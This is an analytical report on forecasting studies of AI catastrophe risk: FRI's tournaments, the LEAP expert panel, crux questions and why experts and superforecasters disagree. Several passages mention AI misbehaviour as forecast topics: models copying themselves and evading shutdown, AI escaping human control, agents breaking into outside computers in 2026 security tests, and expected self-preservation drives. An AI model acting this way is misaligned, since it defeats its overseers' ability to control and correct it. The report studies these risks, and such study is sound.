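Adding more kinds of disaster, with the deadline still at 2100, reduces the ratio from about 200 to 6.5. Moving the deadline to 3023 reduces it only from 6.5 to 1.6. The gap in percentage points instead grows from about 20 to 27 with the first change and falls to 10 with the second. Karger's view that the dispute is largely about timing fits the percentage points much better than the ratios.

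The definition of the outcome had a similar effect in the 2022 tournament, which involved a larger group. According to Rodriguez and Harris, experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only about twice theirs for catastrophe.

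Even for the death of 60% of humanity, the ratio is still 47, so the camps disagree about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive. Blake, a skeptic, pointed out that besides an AI turning on its makers, the question would include a nuclear war that broke out because AI had changed the balance of power, or a virus designed with AI. Given how widely people would be using AI, Blake found it hard to think of anything short of an asteroid that could kill so many people without AI playing a major part. Broad questions therefore include war and disease, which people can fear without accepting any of the arguments about misaligned AI.

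### The year AI takes over

FRI also asked when, if ever, participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The threshold was AI having at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants said they would not necessarily regard this change as bad, so the dates are not forecasts of harm.

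The skeptics' answer is puzzling because they also gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, yet they seem to expect another 350 years before it dominates. They had reasons to expect some delay, such as slow progress in robotics and tasks that still need people, but Rosenberg and colleagues list the length of the gap among their unanswered questions. Karger suspects that the two camps had different things in mind when they agreed on the 95%. The definition covers only cognitive work, and a panel of American economists would decide whether AI had met it. If the remaining 5% includes work that everything else depends on, AI could meet the definition and still need people.

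Disagreement about timing could explain all or only part of the dispute over extinction, depending on how likely skeptics think AI is to become dominant by 2100. If AI can cause an existential catastrophe only after it becomes dominant, and the concerned camp is certain this will happen by 2100, then their 20% is the risk once AI dominates. A skeptic who accepted that figure would need to put the chance of dominance by 2100 at 0.6% to arrive at 0.12%. If the skeptic put that chance at 10%, timing would account for a factor of ten, and something else would account for the remaining factor of about 17.

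FRI asked for a date rather than the probability of dominance by 2100, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. But 0.6% would be strikingly low for someone who is 90% sure of powerful AI by the same year. Timing probably explains much of the gap but still leaves a large part unexplained.

### Whether rapid growth would be good news

FRI asked participants for the probability that, in some year up to 2070, world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15%. Comparing output with its record, rather than with the previous year, keeps a rebound from a recession from counting. The median answer was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among skeptics. Answers ranged from 15% to 75% among the concerned and from 0.1% to 11.2% among the skeptics, so every concerned participant thought such growth more likely than any skeptic did.

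People who expected rapid growth also tended to give a higher chance of catastrophe, with a correlation of 0.72 across the project. It would be natural to conclude that they feared AI because they expected it to transform the economy. But participants did not agree about what growth would mean for the risk:

| If the growth happens, the forecast of catastrophe | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
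| rises | 5 | 5 |
| falls | 2 | 6 |
| stays the same | 4 | 0 |

Answers differed widely, even between Vincent and Stella, who were both in the concerned camp. Vincent would put the risk at 60% if the growth happened and 13.9% if it didn't, reasoning that AI that can transform the economy probably has much in common with AI that can destroy the world. Stella would put it at 1% if the growth happened and 19.8% if it didn't, reasoning that people would by then have learned to control very powerful systems, and that a catastrophe would require those methods to fail on later ones.

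Stella was relying on a clause in the rules that excluded anything produced by AI that was outside human control. A "no" could therefore mean that AI had fallen short of everyone's expectations, or that it had escaped control before the boom could start. Anyone who thinks the second outcome is likely has good reason to find a "yes" reassuring. Vincent's explanation did not mention the clause, and some of the disagreement may come from how closely people read the rules.

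The skeptics also disagreed, though their numbers were much smaller. Rapid growth would raise Ash's estimate from 0.1% to 0.5% and lower Dean's from 1% to 0.7%. Flint saw no connection, reasoning that extinction would come from badly misaligned AI whether or not the economy had boomed. After such growth, Stella's estimate would be far closer to Dean's than to Vincent's.

For the concerned camp, this question had a median value of information of 8.93% of the maximum, higher than any question due to resolve by 2030. For the skeptics, it was 0.02%. By FRI's measure, learning the answer would be expected to widen the disagreement between a typical pair by about 5%. So whether someone expects rapid growth is a good predictor of their camp, but it does not explain why the camps disagree about catastrophe.

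### Which claim is extraordinary?

Rosenberg and colleagues also suspected that some of the disagreement was not really about AI. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics found sudden human extinction hard to believe because the world usually changes slowly and humans have lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. Less intelligent species, including large mammals on most continents, died out after humans arrived, so the concerned participants doubted that people would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

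Each camp used a different *reference class*, the set of past cases from which someone estimates how likely a new event is. The choice greatly affects the estimate. If humans have survived for 300,000 years, a crude estimate of the chance that they die out in the next 77 is 77 ÷ 300,000, or about 0.03%. Many skeptics gave similar numbers. But none of those years included advanced AI, so the record is much better evidence about the danger from asteroids than about the danger from AI.

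The comparison with other species also has problems. Plenty of less intelligent animals have survived humans, and some have thrived. Mammoths also couldn't influence what humans wanted, whereas people train AI systems and can at least try to influence their goals.

Wesley, a concerned participant, sensibly concluded from this that conflicting reference classes should make people doubt extremely confident starting points. Suppose a skeptic thinks the comparison with other species has a 5% chance of being right, and that it implies a 20% risk. The skeptic's overall forecast must then be at least 1%. To stay at 0.12%, they can give the comparison a chance of at most 0.6%. A skeptic could reply that this reasoning could give any frightening story a few percent, and that many such stories have come to nothing. Blake's example was Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began.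 A record of false alarms is a fair reason to give the comparison little weight, but it hardly justifies a weight as low as 0.6%.

The camps also trusted different kinds of argument. Blake thought that theories usually fail in practice unless they have a firm basis in something like mathematics. Gus distrusted thought experiments after spending a lot of time on them at college. Wesley thought the case for worry required no elaborate theory, because people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

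Some skeptics would sharply raise their risk estimates if AI were shown to be able to copy itself and evade shutdown. If the METR question on this resolved yes, Gus would go from 0.5% to 5% and Kim from 0.02% to 5%. James gave such a result less weight because a model might only barely meet the criteria, and people would probably respond by strengthening safeguards.

The contrast between theory and evidence only partly separates the skeptics from the concerned group. The skeptics' chain argument is a theory with many steps, and Xander, on the concerned side, relied heavily on measured trends in AI progress.

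### Does "worldview" explain the gap?

FRI calls these broader differences a disagreement between worldviews. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that significant evidence supported both this hypothesis and the one about long-term expectations. The evidence for the worldview hypothesis is weaker, because FRI asked people directly about dates and probabilities but inferred their worldviews largely from the comments in which they defended their forecasts. Saying that skeptics give low forecasts because they distrust theories that predict extinction is close to restating that they don't believe the high ones.

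A worldview would explain more if it also predicted people's opinions on other subjects. There is some evidence that it does, since Karger recalled that people's beliefs about different risks were correlated in the 2022 tournament. He suggested that some people may see the world as more fragile than others do. That could explain part of the gap, but not why it was so much wider over AI.

Rosenberg and colleagues argue that people who disagreed only about facts would change their minds when they learned new facts. But they acknowledge that discussion gave participants little new evidence about the future of AI, so a purely factual disagreement could also have lasted the eight weeks. Participants did respond to some new facts. One concerned participant, who had used the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction as a reference class, lowered their forecast from 22.9%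 to 17.5% after learning that the record was less bleak than they had thought.

There is better evidence that the camps trusted different people. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put existential risk from AI at 5% or more by 2030. It scored 1.15% of the maximum possible informativeness for them and 0.43% for the concerned camp. The question of whether leading alignment researchers would halve their own estimates scored 2.43% for the concerned camp and zero for the median skeptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think that most participants did not plan to follow the crowd, but would treat a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence. Gus saw no reason to follow researchers who thought so differently and had not been convincing so far.

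A shared worldview also can't explain why the skeptics' forecasts differed by a factor of 20,000, or why Vincent and Stella drew opposite conclusions from the same economic boom. At present the term mostly describes the disagreement rather than explains it. FRI wants to know whether people who trust many-step theories about AI also trust such theories in other debates, and whether that trust is associated with better or worse forecasts. If people showed this trust only when the subject was AI, there would be little reason to call it a worldview.

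## What has happened to the forecasts since

By the middle of 2025, enough of the tournament's questions had been resolved for FRI to check each group's accuracy. FRI had also started a much larger project that surveys experts about AI every month. Together, the two provide good evidence about who expected AI to improve quickly, but so far very little about who is right about the risk of catastrophe.

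### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on nuclear weapons, bioweapons, climate technology and AI. Both groups greatly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the result that AI systems later achieved.

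| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasts were furthest off on the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, whereas the experts' median forecast was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035.

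On each test, the experts had given the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. All four results depended on the rapid improvement of large language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. One surprise of this size favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about three. If the results were independent, the four ratios could be multiplied to give a factor of about 65, which would be strong evidence for that view.

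Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts expected faster technological change in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts better than the superforecasters' on AI but worse on climate. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

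Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules do well on those. The participants did show some skill. They easily outperformed a comparison group of educated members of the public, and the median of their forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's. But these questions mostly favoured people who expected the world to stay much as it was, which is many skeptics' starting assumption, so they were a poor test of whether those people would recognise when that assumption was wrong.

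### Does short-range accuracy predict views on risk?

FRI had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would help show whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A study of 169 people has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21 or more, but only if it measures both variables well, and 38 questions measure accuracy rather badly. If half the variation in people's scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.18, and a study of this size would miss it more than a third of the time. Only some of the questions were about AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with skill at predicting AI. The result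 makes it unlikely that nearly all the best forecasters belong to one camp, but they could still lean towards one.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The 2030 results should show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about extinction from those who forecast less well, although 2030 is still a long way from 2100.

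### A panel instead of a debate

FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to survey the panel roughly once a month for three years. The first three surveys included 339 experts (119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it.

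Members of the panel don't work in teams or discuss their answers. Murphy and colleagues say they left out debate because it had not generally resolved disagreements in the tournament. The 2023 project looked for cruxes by recruiting people from two known camps and asking what divided them. LEAP will look for them by identifying clusters of people who answer many questions alike, and then near-term questions on which the clusters differ.

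The experts who responded to the survey differed from those invited. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. FRI corrects for this by giving more weight to people from groups that responded less often. The correction hardly changed the results, but it can only account for characteristics that FRI recorded, and economists interested enough in AI to answer a survey every month may differ from other economists in other ways.

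FRI pays experts up to $2,000 a year and awards prizes for accuracy. For yes-or-no questions it uses the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes something has a 10% chance can expect a score of 0.09 by saying 10%, and 0.10 by saying either 0% or 20%. Forecasters therefore get their lowest expected score by reporting what they believe, and any other answer raises it by the square of the distance from their true belief.

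For very small probabilities, that penalty almost disappears. Someone who believes the risk of a disaster is 1% but reports 0.1% can expect to lose only 0.00008 of a point. The Brier score works well for questions about investment or self-driving taxis, but it gives people little reason to think carefully about whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 soon enough for the score to be useful, either. For such questions, FRI is considering methods that reward people based on how their answers compare with other participants'.

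Checking forecasts against other people's opinions can also cause confusion. In the first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and FRI's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster could expect 80% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if progress is rapid, which they think has a 20% chance of happening, and only 5% to do so otherwise. Their expected vote would be 20%, although the actual vote would be either 80% or 5%. Someone with different expectations about the panel could give the same answer while thinking rapid progress much more likely. A blogger called titotal published an analysis of the problem, and FRI revised its report, according to a comment under FRI's *Introducing LEAP*.

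### Underestimating AI again

LEAP's early results suggest that its experts, like the tournament's, have underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

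A reader replied in the comments that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, and three between them. Five out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, so this result alone is weak evidence of how much AI had improved. The forecast was still far too low for the question FRI had asked.

Better evidence comes from METR, which also measures how long a software task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. When the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Experts and Superforecasters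 Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

In the same wave, the median expert predicted that models would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, and the task length had just doubled within weeks. One jump may exaggerate the trend, but the experts' forecast leaves about four years for a similar improvement.

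AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. In the first wave, the median expert expected that by the end of 2030 the best AI would solve 75% of the problems in FrontierMath, which can take mathematicians hours or days. FRI's question covered only the three easier tiers of the benchmark, and in September 2026 Epoch AI, which runs it, declared even the hardest tier saturated.

Experts aren't necessarily as wrong about everything else. Benchmark performance is the fastest-moving part of AI, and a model can pass a test years before it changes how people work. The experts' AGI forecasts are compatible with that. FRI defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens,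 the median expert's date for it is 2050, and the median superforecaster's is 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the median expert's probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

### What the panel thinks could go wrong

In the ninth wave of its survey, from May to June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe of this kind, depending on how AI develops up to 2030. AI is a capable assistant if progress is slow, and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work if progress is rapid.

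| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert with these forecasts who went from being sure of slow progress to being sure of rapid progress would therefore raise their estimate of the risk this century fivefold. The two camps of 2023 were much further apart than that, by a factor of 32 on whether AI would kill 60% of humanity and by a factor of more than 160 on existential catastrophe. If their members would respond to faster progress roughly as LEAP's experts say they would, agreeing about the speed of AI progress would leave most of their disagreement in place. In the written explanations, both optimists and pessimists accepted that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt people to act before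 a very large one.

The superforecasters were more worried than the experts or the public about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. In 2022, superforecasters had rated extinction from every cause as less likely than experts did. The questions are too different to conclude that superforecasters changed their minds, but those of 2026 evidently do not assume that AI will be harmless.

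The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, was about benefits and included forecasts of economic growth, which the two camps had disputed in 2023. The concerned camp had given a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year up to 2070, and the skeptics had given 2%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected that, if AI progress is rapid, growth in 2050 would be 5% in advanced economies, with a one in ten chance of at least 10%, and about 6% in developing economies, with a one in ten chance of at least 11%. Very high growth is less likely in a single given year than in at least one year up to 2070, but these forecasts look much more like the skeptics' than the concerned camp's, even though they assume that AI surpasses people by 2030.

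### Where the cruxes of 2023 stand

The table lists five of the questions that FRI tested as possible cruxes. All five have a deadline of 2030, so none of them can resolve as "no" before then. The evidence up to October 2026 does not clearly resolve any of them as "yes".

| Crux | What counts as a yes | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Replication and shutdown evasion | METR or a similar group finds that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory | AI agents broke into outside computers in 2026; open |
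| Escalating warning shots | AI causes a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, then within three years another at least ten times as bad on either measure | LEAP's forecasts of a different harm event; open |
| Alignment researchers | At least three of five named researchers say they have halved their estimates of the risk | Depends on what the five say; open |
| Superforecasters | The tournament's median superforecaster puts existential risk from AI at 5% or more | Superforecasters now expect AI to matter more; open |
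| Solution to alignment | Most people who have thought carefully about a theoretical solution agree that it should work | Developers still struggle to keep agents within limits; open |

The first crux has come closest to being answered yes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Several skeptics had asked for this kind of real-world demonstration in 2023. But the crux requires an independent evaluator to find that an AI can copy its own model to a server, obtain the money and computing power to keep running, and resist its developers' attempts to switch it off. An agent that can break into a server may not be able to do all of this. Both companies paused some of their work afterwards, which is roughly how James, a skeptic, had expected people to respond to such evidence.

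For the warning shots, LEAP provides only an indirect comparison. The median expert gave a 62% chance of the smaller AI disaster by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031, which together imply about a 15% chance by 2031. The median skeptic of 2023 gave the crux a 0.25% chance, but the two questions count different events. An accident that killed 60 people would satisfy LEAP's question and not come close to satisfying the crux. Two cyberattacks that did $2 billion and $20 billion of damage would satisfy the crux, but they would satisfy LEAP's question only if they killed enough people. The 15% is therefore mainly useful as a sign that experts now consider serious accidents quite possible within a few years.

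Government action was not among the strongest cruxes, but three concerned participants lowered their forecasts in 2023 because of the political reaction to GPT-4. LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, but it is probably still evidence about whether governments will intervene. Precise questions prevent arguments about whether an event counts, but they often exclude near misses that could reasonably change people's beliefs.

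AI has advanced most in areas that were least likely to change the participants' minds. Rosenberg and colleagues found that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were not strong cruxes for either camp. Most skeptics already expected very capable AI this century, so impressive results such as Olympiad medals and long software tasks were unlikely to change their views. The concerned camp paid more attention to alignment, while the skeptics focused more on lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in practice.

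### Asking the same people again

The tournament's forecasts date from October 2022 and the collaboration's from May 2023. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* mentions FRI's plans to run the exercise again. The crux about superforecasters can't resolve properly until somebody asks them for new forecasts. LEAP's published results can't substitute for these because they come from a different panel and don't show how the views of the 22 participants or the tournament's forecasters have changed.

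The AI experts of 2022 gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, with the same threshold of 10% of humanity. LEAP's median expert gave 10%, even assuming rapid progress. These two figures don't show whether experts have become less worried or whether anyone changed their mind, because LEAP's experts are different people, chosen in another way, and many of them are economists or work in policy.

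The same thing can happen within a panel when people leave. Suppose 80 members put a risk at 1% and 20 put it at 20%, so the average is 4.8%. If 20 of the less worried members leave, the average rises to 5.75% without anyone changing their forecast. This much dropout is realistic, since the number of LEAP's experts completing each wave fell by 23% from the first to the second, although it then fell by only another 4%.

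FRI solved this by comparing answers to the same question from the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first wave and the eighth, about nine months apart. They rated how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as farming. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because the superforecasters' average rose more. The tournament's four months of discussion had produced no such convergence on AI risk, but this scale measures AI's impact, and people can agree about that while disagreeing about how likely AI is to kill people.

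Averages also hide individual changes. About 15% of the participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. Some of them presumably had good reasons, but people also give different answers to the same question on different days. Researchers can measure this variation by asking a random sample of the panel again after a week or two, when little has happened. If those answers vary almost as much as they did over nine months, most of the individual changes are noise.

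Surveying the same people repeatedly can make a panel less representative, because those who stay may be more interested in AI than those who leave, and answering questions about AI every month may change how they think about it. A good panel therefore recruits some new members in each period, using the original method. If the new and long-standing members give similar answers, the repeated surveys probably haven't changed members' opinions much. If their answers differ, the panel no longer represents experts in general, though it can still show how its members' views change.

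### Did people move as they said they would?

The 2023 participants also recorded how they expected to react to future events, which makes a stricter test possible. In Kahneman's experience, people accept a test beforehand and then find a reason to dismiss the result. A written forecast such as "if this happens, I will say 30%" makes such a dismissal much easier to notice.

Yael, from the concerned camp, gave a forecast of 22.9%, which would rise to 30.5% after a yes on the replication crux and fall to 19.4% after a no. If METR reports such abilities in 2029 and Yael then forecasts 24%, Yael may still have updated properly on the report, because other events by then may have been reassuring. The 30.5% is an average over all the ways the world might look if the answer is yes, so a single later forecast can differ from it for good reasons.

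More participants would help only up to a point, since the same news reaches all of them. It would be better to compare people who predicted large changes in their forecasts with people who predicted small ones. Suppose that after a question resolved yes, participants who had predicted a ten-point rise went up by six points on average, and those who had predicted no change went down by two. The second group's drop suggests that other news lowered everyone's forecasts by about two points. Relative to that group, the first group moved up eight points, or four-fifths of what they had predicted. If both groups had moved by the same amount, their predictions would have been worthless.

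This check can be done before 2030. Suppose the incidents of 2026 have raised Yael's estimate of a yes on the replication crux from 31.5% to 60%. Yael's forecast of catastrophe should then be about 26% (0.6 × 30.5% + 0.4 × 19.4% = 26.1%). Somebody could ask all 22 participants for both numbers today and count how many have changed their forecasts as their earlier answers implied. The calculation assumes that the incidents affect the forecast of catastrophe only through the crux, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask further questions, not proof of inconsistency.

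The test is much easier to apply to the concerned participants than to the skeptics. If the replication crux resolves as a no, Yael's forecast should be 3.5 points lower than in 2023, which is noticeable in principle. Blake's should fall from 0.20% to 0.196%, a change too small for any survey to detect. Several skeptics said they would become much more worried if AI demonstrated dangerous abilities, but this can be tested only if such a demonstration happens.

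## Who took part, and how the camps were drawn

FRI selected the 22 participants in the 2023 project because it expected them to disagree. The initial gap between the camps therefore resulted from recruitment and does not show how divided researchers are in general. The selection also affects how far FRI's other results can be trusted, including who changed their forecasts, how civil the discussion was, and why the two camps seemed to think so differently.

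### How FRI found them

FRI chose the nine superforecasters and two domain experts in the skeptical camp partly because they had given forecasts below 1% in the 2022 tournament. FRI's researchers or other participants had also noticed them there for giving good reasons and being collaborative. For the other camp, Rosenberg and colleagues wanted good communicators who would probably put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from Open Philanthropy staff, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, including people from the research organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. They classed all eleven people in this second camp as domain experts, though several also had strong public records in short-range forecasting.

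The 10% threshold was much harder to meet than the 1% threshold. The tournament's median superforecaster had put AI extinction at 0.38%, so more than half of the superforecasters would have qualified as skeptics. The median AI expert had put it at 3%, so an expert at 10% was probably well above the median, even though existential catastrophe is a slightly broader outcome than extinction. Anyone who reads the 2023 project as a debate between superforecasters and experts will therefore overestimate how worried experts are.

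The 2022 experts were also unrepresentative of their fields. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. About 42% of the experts who joined had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

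### The funder's part

Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 project, suggested the skeptics' reading, and influenced who joined the concerned camp, since its staff recommended or approved the experts. Its program officer Luke Muehlhauser said in the call for volunteers that it had not funded the 2022 tournament and that he expected to fund later forecasting work on such risks.

Open Philanthropy spends money on reducing AI risk, so it has an interest in how people judge that risk. But its involvement in 2023 would mostly have strengthened the case for worry, by supplying able advocates and good reading. The skeptics still finished at 0.12%, so it is hard to blame the funder for the lack of convergence. The more likely problem is that the group represented a narrow range of concerns, because someone who feared AI for reasons unfamiliar to Open Philanthropy's staff was less likely to be invited.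 FRI gave everyone aliases, so outsiders can't check how many of the eleven already knew each other.

### Outlook, profession and social circle

The concerned camp had no superforecasters and the skeptical camp had only two experts, so almost any difference between the camps could be a difference between professions. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and preferred to start from past frequencies, but superforecasters earn their title on questions where starting from past frequencies usually works. The skeptics also answered emails promptly and met deadlines, which forecasting as a hobby probably requires. Some early readers of FRI's report suspected that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences, but that might be equally true of anyone who chooses an unusual research career.

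The same problem affects the finding that each camp trusted its own side. The skeptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, but nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters themselves, so it was a question about their own colleagues. A machine-learning engineer who doubted the risk might have cared much less what superforecasters thought.

FRI had few or no such engineers, and no superforecasters who feared AI. The project also lacked people at either extreme of opinion on the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts two well-known computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Their disagreement shows that technical knowledge doesn't dictate an outlook. FRI's most worried participant started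 at 65%, so nobody in the project thought catastrophe almost certain.

### Choosing people for extreme answers

Forecasts vary partly by chance. Suppose a person's forecast is equally likely to be 0.5%, 1% or 2% on any given day. Researchers who recruit only people with forecasts below 1% will include this person only on a 0.5% day. When they ask again, they should expect an average of about 1.2%, more than double the first answer, even if nobody has discussed AI with the person in between. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and it makes people chosen for extreme answers look more moderate the next time.

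There may be a trace of it in FRI's data. One skeptic, recruited for a forecast below 1%, began the 2023 project at 3%. By then the definition had been broadened and GPT-4 had come out, so the increase may not have been due to chance. One concerned participant began at 4%, though FRI had expected everyone in that camp to be above 10%. FRI had chosen that camp by reputation, and its guess about this participant was wrong.

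Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the eight weeks, and none raised theirs. The change in the political climate, which three of the six mentioned, is a better explanation for this than regression to the mean. FRI asked everyone for a new forecast at the start, which should already have reflected most of the drift from 2022. Regression after that would tend to move forecasts within a camp in both directions, because some people would have started on a high day and others on a low one. The drift could still have affected the project if people's moods about AI last for months.

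The skeptics had also already taken part in the tournament. Anyone persuaded by its discussions to give a forecast well above 1% would not have qualified, so FRI was trying again to persuade people who had probably been unpersuaded the first time. Their resistance in 2023 is therefore weaker evidence of how superforecasters who had never heard the arguments would respond.

Choosing collaborative people probably made the discussions more pleasant than they would have been between randomly paired opponents. Moderators still had to intervene a few times, and four of the 22 participants were dissatisfied with the other camp. The lack of convergence is also more striking because the participants were chosen to be collaborative.

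### Whether there were really two camps

At the start, the most worried skeptic gave a forecast of 3%, which was 30 times the skeptics' median but only one percentage point below the forecast of the least worried concerned participant. Blake, a skeptic, put the other camp's name, "risk-concerned", in scare quotes because Blake also felt concerned about the risk and was only "technically" a skeptic.

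Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they seem to have measured many sets of views about AI risk, not two. Splitting people by a single forecast was a sensible way to ensure that the camps would disagree, but it was poorly suited to discovering what kinds of opinion exist. It puts people who reach the same forecast for opposite reasons in one camp, and it can separate people who agree about nearly everything except how to turn their views into a probability.

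Field instead tried to derive the groups from people's answers, by asking AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements and looking at which answers went together. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI. Others tended to expect advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" perspectives.

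The table gives the average answers by profession, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
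| Technical researchers should be concerned | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differed sharply from the others on whether the danger is overstated, but hardly at all on whether AI will want to preserve itself. The agreement on self-preservation is surprising because that belief is close to instrumental convergence, which much of the case for worry depends on. Perhaps many academics expect AI to have such drives and think people can manage them.

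The two perspectives also look more like two ends of a loose scale than two separate groups of people. Across the whole survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was 0.25 or more, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

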